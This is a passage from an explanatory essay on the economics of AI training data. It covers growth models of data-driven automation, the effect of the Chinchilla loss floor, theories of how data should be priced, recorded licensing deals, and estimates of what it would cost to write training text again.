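Jones and Tonetti chose their elasticity for a different model, so the first row shows only what such a small value would imply here. Even with the values taken from language models, "full automation" is a limit that the economy approaches ever more slowly. The early phase can still be fast. In one of Farboodi and colleagues' simulations, the automated share of tasks at first grows roughly in proportion to time, and it slows markedly only after reaching about 95 per cent.

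When tasks differ, better machines at first make workers more valuable, because the products of automated tasks are plentiful and those of human tasks are scarce. But workers also move into fewer tasks, which lowers the price of what they make. In the long run the two effects cancel exactly, so wages rise to a ceiling and stay there. If σ is above 1/η and automation remains partial, wages grow without limit, although capital's share of income still approaches 100 per cent.

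This reverses a familiar result. When the quality of machines is fixed, workers earn more if their tasks are hard to replace with other tasks. But once data accumulates, the paper describes labour as training its own replacement, because the same difficulty makes the economy produce more of the human tasks, which generates the data needed to automate them.

Data collection is also inefficient in a market, because every producer can use all the data for free and so ignores its future value when deciding what to produce today. In a simplified economy with two groups of tasks and no workers, Farboodi and colleagues find that a planner would go further in the direction the market takes in the long run. When σ is below 1/η, the planner would put extra capital into data-poor tasks early on, accepting lower output to remove the bottleneck sooner. When σ is above 1/η, the planner would favour data-rich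 tasks even more than the market does. The planner and the market make the same choices only when σ equals 1/η. In a simulation that included workers, with σ at 0.5, the planner's choices sped up automation.

### When data from one task helps with another

A model that has learned to draft emails will probably also be better at writing advertisements, though not at steering a car. To allow for this, Farboodi and colleagues replace a task's own data with its effective data, a weighted sum over all tasks:

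effective data for task i = sum of W(i, j) × D_j

The weight W(i, j) measures how useful data about task j is for task i. If every task can be reached from every other through a chain of useful links, and these chains have a maximum length and a minimum strength, the economy eventually reaches full automation for any values of σ and η. A task that attracts no capital still benefits from the data of tasks that do, so no part of the economy falls behind permanently.

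Spillovers have little effect on how fast productivity grows in the long run. If they make every unit of data count tenfold, productivity rises once by a factor of 10^η, which is about 1.6 when η is 0.2, and then grows as slowly as before. In the simulations with spillovers, the automated share grows roughly with the logarithm of time.

Over shorter periods, the pattern of links matters a great deal. Suppose that a core of tasks, such as software work, has plenty of data and strong internal links, and only weak links to the rest of the economy. Taking people's productivity as 1, machines take over the first task outside the core when their productivity there reaches

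(αL / ((1 − α)K))^(1/σ) × P^((σ−1)/σ)

Here α is the core's share of all tasks, L and K are the amounts of labour and capital, and P is the productivity of capital in the core. If L equals K, α is one half and σ is 2, the threshold is the square root of P. In that case, if machines in the core are 100 times as productive as people, machines elsewhere must be 10 times as productive as people to be worth using, because moving a computer out of the core sacrifices so much output. Stronger links inside the core can therefore delay automation in the rest of the economy. Farboodi and colleagues present this as a general effect, but their formula gives it only when σ is above 1. When σ is below 1, so that tasks are complements, the exponent is negative and a more productive core lowers the threshold.

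### How capital turns slow growth into an explosion

The amount of capital has been fixed in the analysis so far. If households can save and build more capital, the same weak returns to data produce infinite output in finite time.

Suppose that machines already do all the work, so output is D^η × K, and that the economy invests a share s of output in new capital. Each unit of output adds one unit of data and s units of capital. Ignoring wear and tear, capital is eventually about s times the stock of data, so data grows at the rate

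dD/dt ≈ s × D^(1+η)

Because the exponent is greater than 1, each doubling of the data takes less time than the one before, by a factor of 2^(−η). If the exponent were 1, data would grow exponentially and every doubling would take the same time. When η is 0.28, the factor is 0.82, so if the first doubling takes 10 years, the next takes 8.2 and the one after that 6.8. Infinitely many doublings would then take about 57 years in total, or about 245 years if η were 0.06. The total is finite for any η above zero, so data would become infinite by a finite date.

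Farboodi and colleagues prove the result for households that choose how much to save, assuming identical tasks and capital that wears out. The result depends on data and capital growing together, with each increasing the other. Growth fades if capital is fixed, and is at most steady and exponential if capital grows but productivity doesn't. Wages still stagnate because the growing stock of machines keeps displacing workers from their remaining tasks.

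Infinite output is physically impossible, so some limit that the model omits, such as a shortage of energy or raw materials, must bind first. The irreducible loss in the Chinchilla equation is another omitted limit, and it can bind much sooner.

### Putting the floor back into the loss

As an illustration, the table compares the reciprocal of loss with and without the published floor, E = 1.69. It uses the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper and assumes a model so large that its size no longer affects loss. Both columns start at 1 for a trillion tokens.

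| Training tokens | Reciprocal of loss, no floor | Reciprocal of loss, with floor | Elasticity with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.027 |
| 10 trillion | 1.91 | 1.05 | 0.015 |
| 100 trillion | 3.63 | 1.07 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 trillion | 6.92 | 1.09 | 0.004 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.11 | 0 |

Without the floor, ten times the text raises the reciprocal of loss by 91 per cent. With the floor, even an infinite amount of text raises it by only about 11 per cent. The last column shows why. When the loss has a floor, the elasticity is

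β × (B/D^β) / (E + B/D^β)

The elasticity is β multiplied by the share of the loss that more data can still remove. At a trillion tokens that share is less than a tenth, so the elasticity is 0.027 rather than the full β of 0.28. It keeps falling towards zero as data grows, which a constant η can't reproduce.

The corrected Chinchilla constants widen the gap between the estimates with and without a floor. Without a floor, the higher β means that ten times the data gives a gain of 2.3 times instead of 1.9. With the corrected floor of 1.82, which is also higher, increasing the data from a trillion to 10 trillion tokens gives a gain of 2.6 per cent instead of 4.8, and increasing it from a trillion tokens without limit gives only 4.7 per cent. An economist who updated β but not the floor would therefore move the estimate in the wrong direction.

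Two changes can make the limit less severe. The first is to start from a billion tokens instead of a trillion, since records of a particular task are much scarcer than web text. Unlimited data would then raise the reciprocal of loss by 73 per cent. The second is to raise the reciprocal to a power. A power of 6.9 increases the limit from 1.11 to 2. Neither change removes the limit, and the model's two striking results both require productivity to grow without limit. In the economy with identical tasks, if capital starts out as productive as people and can improve by only 11 per cent, people keep 47 per cent of the tasks permanently. The explosion also disappears, because each doubling of output eventually takes a constant time when productivity is bounded.

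Farboodi and colleagues defend unbounded productivity by arguing that the cost of using machines would approach zero even if productivity stayed the same. A firm choosing between people and machines compares the cost of doing the task each way. For machines, this cost is the rental price of capital divided by its productivity, and the rental price falls as the economy builds more capital. They add that they are interested in how productive capital is in one task relative to another, because these ratios determine which tasks machines take over first.

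This is a reasonable defence of eventual automation in a growing economy, but it attributes that automation to capital instead of data. It doesn't apply to the results with fixed capital, and it doesn't restore the explosion result. If productivity in each task had a ceiling, the ratios would also change. The productivity ratio between two tasks would settle at the ratio of their ceilings, so data-rich tasks could not increase their lead indefinitely.

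### Is the floor relevant to productivity?

A better argument for dropping E is that much of the irreducible loss may be harmless. A model may write well even if it can't predict which of several suitable words a writer chose. Productivity might then depend on the reciprocal of the reducible loss B/D^β, which is D^β/B. This has the form f × D^η and doesn't require assuming that E is zero.

The difficulty is then the claim that output doubles every time avoidable mistakes halve. This can be roughly true while mistakes are common. Suppose an AI agent stops at each error, and fixing it takes as long as 1,000 steps of work. The table shows the share of its time the agent spends working.

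| Steps between errors | Share of time spent working | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | – |
| 1,000 | 50% | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 91% | 1.8 times |
| 100,000 | 99% | 1.09 times |

When errors are common, cutting them to a tenth raises output by more than half of the tenfold gain that the reciprocal rule predicts. Once errors are rare, further cuts add little, because even an agent that never makes a mistake takes time to do the work. A reciprocal rule could therefore be a fair approximation for tasks that AI still does badly, but it would overstate the value of more data for tasks that AI already does well.

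Ali Merali's workplace experiments give a rough check on the size of η. If the extra text, about 3.2 times as much for ten times the compute, caused all the time saved, the elasticity η would be about 0.05 for office work and 0.11 for translation. Both are well below 0.28, even though the calculation credits text with everything that larger models and better methods contributed. They are closer to Jones and Tonetti's guess than to a scaling exponent. However, the participants were people working with AI, so the figures don't measure what machines could do alone.

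### Why data about a task might not wear out

The models also differ in how long data keeps its value. Jones and Tonetti assume that data becomes worthless after a single period, mainly to simplify the mathematics. In the forecasting models, it loses value over time because the quantity being forecast keeps changing. Farboodi and colleagues assume that it never loses value. Each task in their model stays fixed, so an AI system that has learned to do it can always do it.

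The assumption that data keeps its value is convincing for sewing up a wound or translating a sentence of standard French. It is much less convincing for preparing a tax return or finding flaws in new software, where the rules or the material change every year. If data in the economy with identical tasks lost half its value every seven years, with periods of one year and η at 0.28, the stock would stop growing at about 38 units. Machines would level off at 2.8 times people's productivity, and people would keep about 27 per cent of the tasks. In the table without decay, people's share is below 10 per cent and still falling.

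When capital grows, decay at a constant rate can delay the explosion without ruling it out, because growth in proportion to D^(1+η) exceeds a loss in proportion to D once the stock of data is large enough. Farboodi and colleagues include a decay term for data, −ρD, in the description of their simulations but not in the equation in their main text.

The model represents a changing world by adding new tasks, rather than by making data about old tasks go out of date. A new task starts with no data of its own, which gives people a temporary advantage over machines. People do the task first if it has little in common with existing ones, and they produce the records that later train machines, but machines can take over a task almost immediately if it closely resembles existing ones. The outcome depends on how quickly new tasks appear and how strongly data spills over from old tasks.

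For a buyer of data, this is nearly the same as depreciation. When a tax code changes, one can say that last year's returns have lost part of their value, or that a similar new task has replaced the old one. Either way, the old returns are worth only as much as they help with the new code. In the model, that amount is the spillover weight W between the two tasks. Neither the Chinchilla experiments nor a data elasticity taken from them estimates W.

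## Pricing models and recorded deals: what training data sells for

In the growth models, data is a by-product of work and nobody has to buy it. A company that pays for data must decide how much to buy, and the seller must decide how much to produce and what to charge. Several recent theories model these decisions, some starting from a scaling law, but their predictions are hard to match with the prices in recorded deals.

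### A buyer with diminishing returns

*Selling Data as a Digital Good with Scaling Valuations* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a buyer values x units of data at v × x^α, where v measures how much data matters to that buyer. The exponent α sets how quickly returns diminish. It is between 0 and 1 and is the same for all buyers. The seller can produce any amount of data at a cost of c per unit.

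A buyer who can purchase at cost keeps buying until one more unit is worth only c. The marginal benefit is αv/x^(1−α), so the buyer stops at

x* = (αv/c)^(1/(1−α))

For example, suppose α is 0.5, v is 20, and each billion tokens costs $1 million, with data measured in billions of tokens and money in millions of dollars.

| Tokens bought (billions) | Total value | Total cost | Net gain | Marginal benefit per billion |
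|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 225 | 300 | 225 | 75 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0.50 |

At 25 billion tokens, another billion is worth about 2 million dollars and costs 1 million, so the buyer keeps buying. At 100 billion tokens, the marginal benefit equals the price and the buyer stops, because further data would still have value, but less than it costs.

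Because data is nonrival, the seller can give a second buyer a copy of the same tokens at no extra cost. Two such buyers together gain twice as much from each added token, which makes it worth producing 400 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. With ten buyers, the best amount is 10 trillion, and a seller who could charge each buyer the full value of the data would make a profit of $10 billion. A seller who dealt with the ten buyers one at a time, and never produced more than the current buyer alone would justify, would stop at 100 billion tokens and make a profit of $1.9 billion.

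Li and colleagues prove that this short-sighted seller's share of the possible profit can keep shrinking as the number of buyers grows. Fixing the amount in advance can be just as bad when demand is uncertain. They recommend producing an initial amount based on expected demand, then adding more if a buyer with an unusually high v arrives. For any given α, this guarantees at least a fixed fraction of the profit that a seller with full knowledge of the buyers could expect.

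### Charging buyers whose value is private

A seller who doesn't know v can't charge each buyer the full value. In this case, the profit-maximising amount of data is

D* = (α/c × sum of r_i)^(1/(1−α))

where r_i is buyer i's "virtual value", or zero if that is negative. The virtual value is v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where F(v) is the probability that a buyer's value is below v and f is the corresponding density. The subtraction allows for the discounts that the seller has to give buyers with a high v, who could otherwise pretend to have a lower one.

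Suppose a single buyer's v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30. The virtual value is then 2v − 30, so a buyer with a v below 15 gets nothing, and one with a v of 20 gets 25 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. With the same α and c as before, the formula gives a charge of 15√x + x/2 million dollars for x billion tokens.

| Buyer's v | Tokens bought (billions) | Payment ($ millions) | Average price per billion | Marginal price per billion |
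|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 87.5 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| 25 | 100 | 200 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 30 | 225 | 337.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

Each buyer buys tokens until the marginal benefit equals the marginal price, shown in the last column. The average price is higher than the marginal price in every row, so dividing the payment by the number of tokens would overestimate what the buyer would pay for another token.

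The seller in this example offers quantity discounts. *Non-Linear Pricing Restores Tractability for a Data Seller* (Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) finds that when value rises in proportion to the amount of data and buyers have limited budgets, the best price per record instead stays constant or rises with the amount bought. Buyers can't avoid the higher rates by ordering several small packages under different names, because the packages would contain many of the same records.

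Huang, Zhao and Zhong (2024), in *Selling Training Data*, find conditions under which the seller should offer only the complete dataset at a single price. They consider companies that buy examples to improve a filter for harmful text. A seller might offer a cheaper dataset that corrects every harmful message the filter misses but only some of its false alarms. A company could then loosen its filter until it raised no false alarms, and the cheaper dataset would correct all the harmful messages it missed. Tailored versions are less profitable because companies can adjust their filters in this way.

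A more basic concern is that the main model's value function, v × x^α, doesn't match what the Chinchilla equation implies for a buyer who earns a fixed amount per unit of reduction in loss. That buyer's marginal benefit falls as 1/D^(1+β), where D is the number of tokens, whereas in the model it falls as 1/x^(1−α). If both exponents are 0.366, the corrected Chinchilla value, halving the price makes the power-law buyer purchase 3.0 times as much data and spend 49 per cent more. The buyer who earns from lower loss purchases only 1.7 times as much and spends 17 per cent less. A seller who used the wrong formula could therefore cut prices when raising them would have been better. Li and colleagues extend their result for buyers who are all present at once to any value function that rises with the amount of data, but their profit guarantees rely on the power law.

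### From model quality to revenue

A developer's willingness to pay for text depends on its own customers. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, assume that each potential customer will pay for a model only if its quality reaches a certain minimum. A better model attracts more customers, so the developer can charge more:

p = ω × f(q) − δ × t

Here p is the price of an output token, q is the model's quality, t is the number of tokens sold, and ω and δ are constants. The function f depends on how customers' minimums vary. In the central case, f(q) = ln q, which rises more slowly as q increases. If running the model costs nothing, the most profitable price and quantity are both proportional to f(q), so revenue is proportional to f(q)².

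Quality depends on the number of parameters n and the number of training tokens d:

q = min(a × n^α, b × d^β)

In this fixed-proportions formula, more text doesn't improve a model without more parameters, just as more wheels don't make more bicycles without more frames. With both exponents at 0.3, doubling quality takes about ten times the text and ten times the parameters. The table gives text and revenue relative to the first row.

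| Quality | Training text | Revenue | Revenue gained per added unit of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 100 | 9 | 0.056 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 16 | 0.0078 |

Each doubling of quality adds more revenue than the one before, because the developer sells more tokens at a higher price. But each doubling takes about 100 times the training compute, and that compute eventually costs more than the added revenue.

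Assuming fixed proportions exaggerates how closely text and parameters depend on each other. Hao and Merrill calculate that the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one can replace the other, is about 0.76 in the Chinchilla equation, but it is zero in their own formula. Their theory therefore assigns no value to additional text for a developer who can't afford a larger model, even though it would lower the loss.

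Under the theory, spending on compute falls as hardware improves when text is the scarce input, because the amount of text determines the best model size and better hardware makes the same training run cheaper. A developer that could get twice as much text would want a model about twice as large and would spend about four times as much on training. Hao and Merrill assume that text is free, so they don't derive a price for it. In their framework, the most a developer would pay for the additional text is the extra revenue minus the cost of training and running the larger model.

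They also conclude that, in the central case, compute spending is growing faster than is profitable, because training compute grows fivefold a year and their upper limit is about 4.1-fold. But the fivefold figure counts arithmetic operations, while the limit is in dollars. They estimate that a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations each year, so spending is growing only about 3.6-fold a year, which is within the limit.

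The theory also assumes that the developer is a monopolist, and competition can change the value of text considerably. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) models AI as a tool that raises less skilled workers to its own level of capability. Suppose workers' skills are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and serving customers costs nothing. A monopolist that improves its model from 0.58 to 0.60 raises its revenue by about 0.006. If two companies both have models at 0.58, they compete the price down to zero. The first to reach 0.60 can charge almost 0.02 and win every customer, which brings in almost 0.012. A company in a tie would therefore pay about twice as much as a monopolist for text that produced this improvement, provided its rival couldn't buy the same text.

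### When more text can't replace original work

In these models of quantity and revenue, creators' texts are interchangeable. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) instead models each creator's work as an estimate of the best answer to a user's question. Each estimate has an individual error, which the creator can reduce with effort, and a shared error, which comes from a convention or prejudice common to many creators. Averaging many works removes the individual errors but not the shared one.

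Suppose that each creator's individual error has a variance of 1 and the common error has a variance of 0.04. The precision of the combined estimate from N conventional creators is

1 / (1/N + 0.04)

The precision is 20 for 100 conventional creators and 24.9 for 10,000, and it never exceeds 25. Creators who don't share the common error each add 1 to the precision, so 25 of them are worth as much as any number of conventional ones.

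Dai and colleagues predict that a good AI model makes this problem worse over time, an effect they call the "curse of precision". Creators rely more on a better model, which makes their work more alike. In the example, if the variance of the common error doubles to 0.08, the maximum precision falls from 25 to 12.5. The developer can't prevent this just by buying new human work, because that work now contains the common error too.

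This is a theoretical result about questions with one best answer, and it doesn't show that language models are deteriorating. It also doesn't contradict the experiments in which Mohri and colleagues found that large models eventually did better on unfiltered text. More text can compensate for mistakes that differ from page to page, but not for mistakes the pages share.

In the model, developers underpay original creators the most, relative to the value of their work. Effort h costs a creator ch²/2, but the creator requires a price of ch per unit of effort, so the developer pays ch², twice the creator's cost. If each unit of effort by a fully original creator is worth 1, the socially optimal effort is 1/c, but the developer maximises its profit at an effort of 1/(2c), for which it pays a price of one half per unit. In a large market where all creators are equally conventional, effort is about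 79 per cent of the social optimum.

Dai and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could bargain collectively for all the creators and divide the proceeds according to their contributions. They assume the intermediary knows every creator's costs. In practice, creators would have to report their own costs, and a payment rule based on contributions can give them a reason to lie.

### Why a fair share can be a bad price

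*From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) shows that this happens under leave-one-out and Data Shapley, the two measures of contribution introduced with the filtering experiments. Suppose a buyer would gain 10 million dollars from a newspaper archive, 10 million from a news aggregator's collection, and only 12 million from both, because they overlap. Supplying the data would cost the archive 3 million and the aggregator 5 million, but only the owners know this. A platform asks both for their costs and chooses the purchase with the largest gain after costs. If both answer honestly, it chooses the archive alone.

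The table shows what the archive receives under each payment rule, in millions of dollars, and how its profit changes if it claims a cost of 6 million. The aggregator is honest throughout.

| Payment rule | Payment if honest | Profit if honest | Profit if it claims 6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Shapley | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Myerson or VCG | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Leave-one-out pays the archive nothing, because the buyer could have gained the same 10 million from the aggregator. To avoid a loss, the archive exaggerates its cost so that the platform chooses the aggregator. The Shapley rule pays the archive 5 million, because its data adds 10 million when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. The archive still receives this money if the platform uses the aggregator's data, so it profits most by exaggerating its cost and supplying nothing. Under both rules, the buyer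 gets equally useful data, but supplying it costs 2 million more than necessary.

The remedies come from auction theory. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule pays each owner the benefit it brings to everyone else. The others would gain 5 million without the archive (the buyer's 10 million minus the aggregator's cost) and 10 million with it, before the archive is paid, so the archive receives the 5 million difference. The Myerson rule pays the owner's reported cost plus the most the owner could have added to it without losing the sale, which here is 3 million plus 2 million. The archive gets 5 million whenever it reports a cost below that, so it gains nothing by lying.

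Fan and colleagues prove that the Myerson payment is the lowest that keeps data owners honest and willing to take part. When the platform can choose any combination of data, the Myerson payment equals the VCG payment. But their proofs assume that everyone knows how much the buyer would gain from each combination, which is impractical to measure for a large language model.

Even with perfect information about how much a dataset contributes to each model, its price would usually differ from its value to each buyer. *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that an owner's most profitable price equals the most that one of the buyers would pay, which depends on how much the data improves that buyer's model and on the buyer's remaining budget. If one buyer would pay 10 million dollars and another 6 million, the owner earns most by charging 6 million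 and selling to both. If the second would pay only 4 million, the owner earns most by charging 10 million and selling only to the first.

Zhang and colleagues argue that buyers also benefit from accepting such prices, because underpaid sellers leave the market. The argument depends on their assumption that any price below the owner's most profitable one makes the owner less likely to return, but someone selling an existing archive might gladly accept much less.

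### What buyers have paid

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, list 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025. They find no standard price or unit, and sort the arrangements into fees per item, fees for access to a whole collection, payment for services such as labelling, commissioned work and free public data. The table gives examples with reported sums.

| Form | Seller and buyer | Reported price |
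|---|---|---|
| Per item | HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 a book |
| Per item | Freepik and unnamed AI companies | 2 to 4 cents an image |
| Per item | Video creators, to OpenAI and others | $1 to $4 a minute |
| Access | News Corp and OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years |
| Access | Reddit and Google | About $60 million a year |
| Access | New York Times and Amazon | $20 to $25 million a year |
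| Access | Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI | At least $16 million a year |

The large deals mostly use access fees. Once a developer has paid, using another article costs nothing more, so the fee doesn't measure how much the developer values the last article it uses. The News Corp sum also includes credits for OpenAI's services, which may cost OpenAI less than their face value. The News Corp deal is the only large content licence in the list marked as exclusive, so the list is not enough to estimate how much extra buyers pay to keep text from competitors.

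The list comes from announcements, company filings and news reports, so it probably over-represents large deals with well-known companies. It also includes corporate acquisitions, such as the purchase of 49 per cent of the data-labelling company Scale AI for 14.3 billion dollars. The prices of these acquisitions cover staff, customers and future business as well as data.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count only 7 of the 24 deals as paying the people who created the material. HarperCollins splits its fee equally with authors, and *Le Monde* gives journalists a quarter of its AI revenue, a share they won through their union. Reddit's users and News Corp's journalists receive no share. The count may be too low, since the researchers mark payments to creators as unclear, partial or not applicable in several of the other deals. Still, most of the money appears to go to companies that already hold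 the rights to large collections.

### Spending on expert-made data

Developers also pay people to produce material they can't find or license. Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and assess training examples, had annualized revenue of about $450 million in September 2025. That was more than seven times Reddit's annual fee from Google, but it came from several AI companies, and Mercor had to pay its experts out of it. Buyers typically pay an hourly rate for the expert plus a fee for recruitment, coordination and quality control.

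The main pricing model fits this market better than it fits archives, because the seller produces more data only when a buyer wants it. An archive's owner has already paid to produce the data. If c is close to zero, the formula for D* implies that the owner should supply all the data available, and the parties only have to settle the price.

Expert-written text is expensive. At a hypothetical 50 dollars an hour and 500 finished words an hour, it costs 10 cents a word, or about 7 cents a token, so a trillion tokens would cost about 70 billion dollars. Developers can afford it because they use much less, mainly after pretraining, when they select examples for quality and for particular tasks. Pretraining curves are of little use for estimating what such examples are worth.

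### The cost of writing the text again

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the cost of paying people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that workers type 30 words a minute, with almost no time for thought, and earn 3.85 dollars an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, they put the cost of the text at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the models. Their estimates are 300 times for GPT-4 and 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3, although the DeepSeek-V3 figure is above their summary range.

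The wage and speed assumptions are deliberately chosen to keep the estimates low. They put the value of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 85,560 dollars, although its fifteenth edition cost 32 million dollars to produce. The ratio of estimated value to training cost is less informative, because it also rises when training gets cheaper, making the text look more valuable even if it hasn't changed.

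The next table compares these estimates with prices for a 70,000-word book (about 98,000 tokens). The first row is for a developer who already has 10 trillion tokens. It uses the corrected Chinchilla constants and an assumed value of $100 million for each 0.01 reduction in loss.

| Measure | Amount per book | Amount per token |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the lower loss, under the assumptions above | $1.30 | 0.001 cents |
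| Replacement cost, by Kandpal and Raffel's method | $150 | 0.15 cents |
| Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors | About $3,000 | 3 cents |
| HarperCollins's licence to Microsoft | $5,000 | 5 cents |

The first figure is very uncertain and is calculated as if the book were average web text. But even if a book were worth 100 times as much as average text, it would add 130 dollars of value, a small fraction of the licence fee. To justify the fee through lower loss alone, the developer would have to value each 0.01 reduction at about 380 billion dollars. Book prices therefore probably reflect something other than the effect of 98,000 more tokens of average text.

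### Why cost, value and price differ

Production costs limit the supply of new text, because nobody will write a book for AI companies if the fee doesn't cover the work. The cost of producing existing text has already been paid, so the owner may accept any price above the cost of making the sale. The author may also have already earned money from readers or an employer. Kandpal and Raffel argue that creators deserve compensation for their labour. That is a claim about fairness, and their estimate doesn't predict what a buyer would pay.

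Nonrivalry also means that several buyers can split the cost. If 20 developers train on the same text, each could pay a twentieth, which makes the replacement cost look less prohibitive than it does next to one company's training budget. But the developers would have to share the bill, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

Diminishing returns also make a book's value depend on how much data the buyer already has. Under the assumptions in the table, the same book would be worth about 16,000 dollars to a developer with 10 billion tokens, more than 12,000 times as much as to one with 10 trillion. However, the smaller developer would probably earn less from each improvement.

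The price falls somewhere between the least the owner will accept and the most the buyer will pay, depending on bargaining power and information. Millions of individual writers face a few large developers and have little to negotiate with, whereas a publisher or platform can withhold a whole collection. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that buyers can't judge data without seeing it, and that anyone who sees it can copy it. He et al. think the buyer has the advantage, because it can train small models to test the data, while the owner has only a rough idea of what the data is worth for training. If one collection is worth $10 million and another $2 million, and both owners ask for $6 million, an informed buyer takes only the first. The buyer probably gains this advantage once the owner hands over a sample.

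Copyright can put a price on text that barely lowers a model's loss. Dai and colleagues describe two American rulings from 2025. One court decided that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought, but not on copies it had downloaded from pirate websites. The other accepted Meta's use of pirated books but stressed that better evidence from the authors could have changed the outcome. Anthropic later agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle its case. The sum covers past copying, so it is closer to the price of ending a lawsuit than to the price of training text.

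If the law allows training on an ordinary purchased copy, a developer can get a book's text legally for perhaps 20 dollars. A developer who pays 5,000 dollars for a licence must then be paying for other things, such as a convenient format and protection from a less favourable ruling. Licence fees could fall sharply if courts consistently allowed training on purchased copies, and rise if they required permission from every author.
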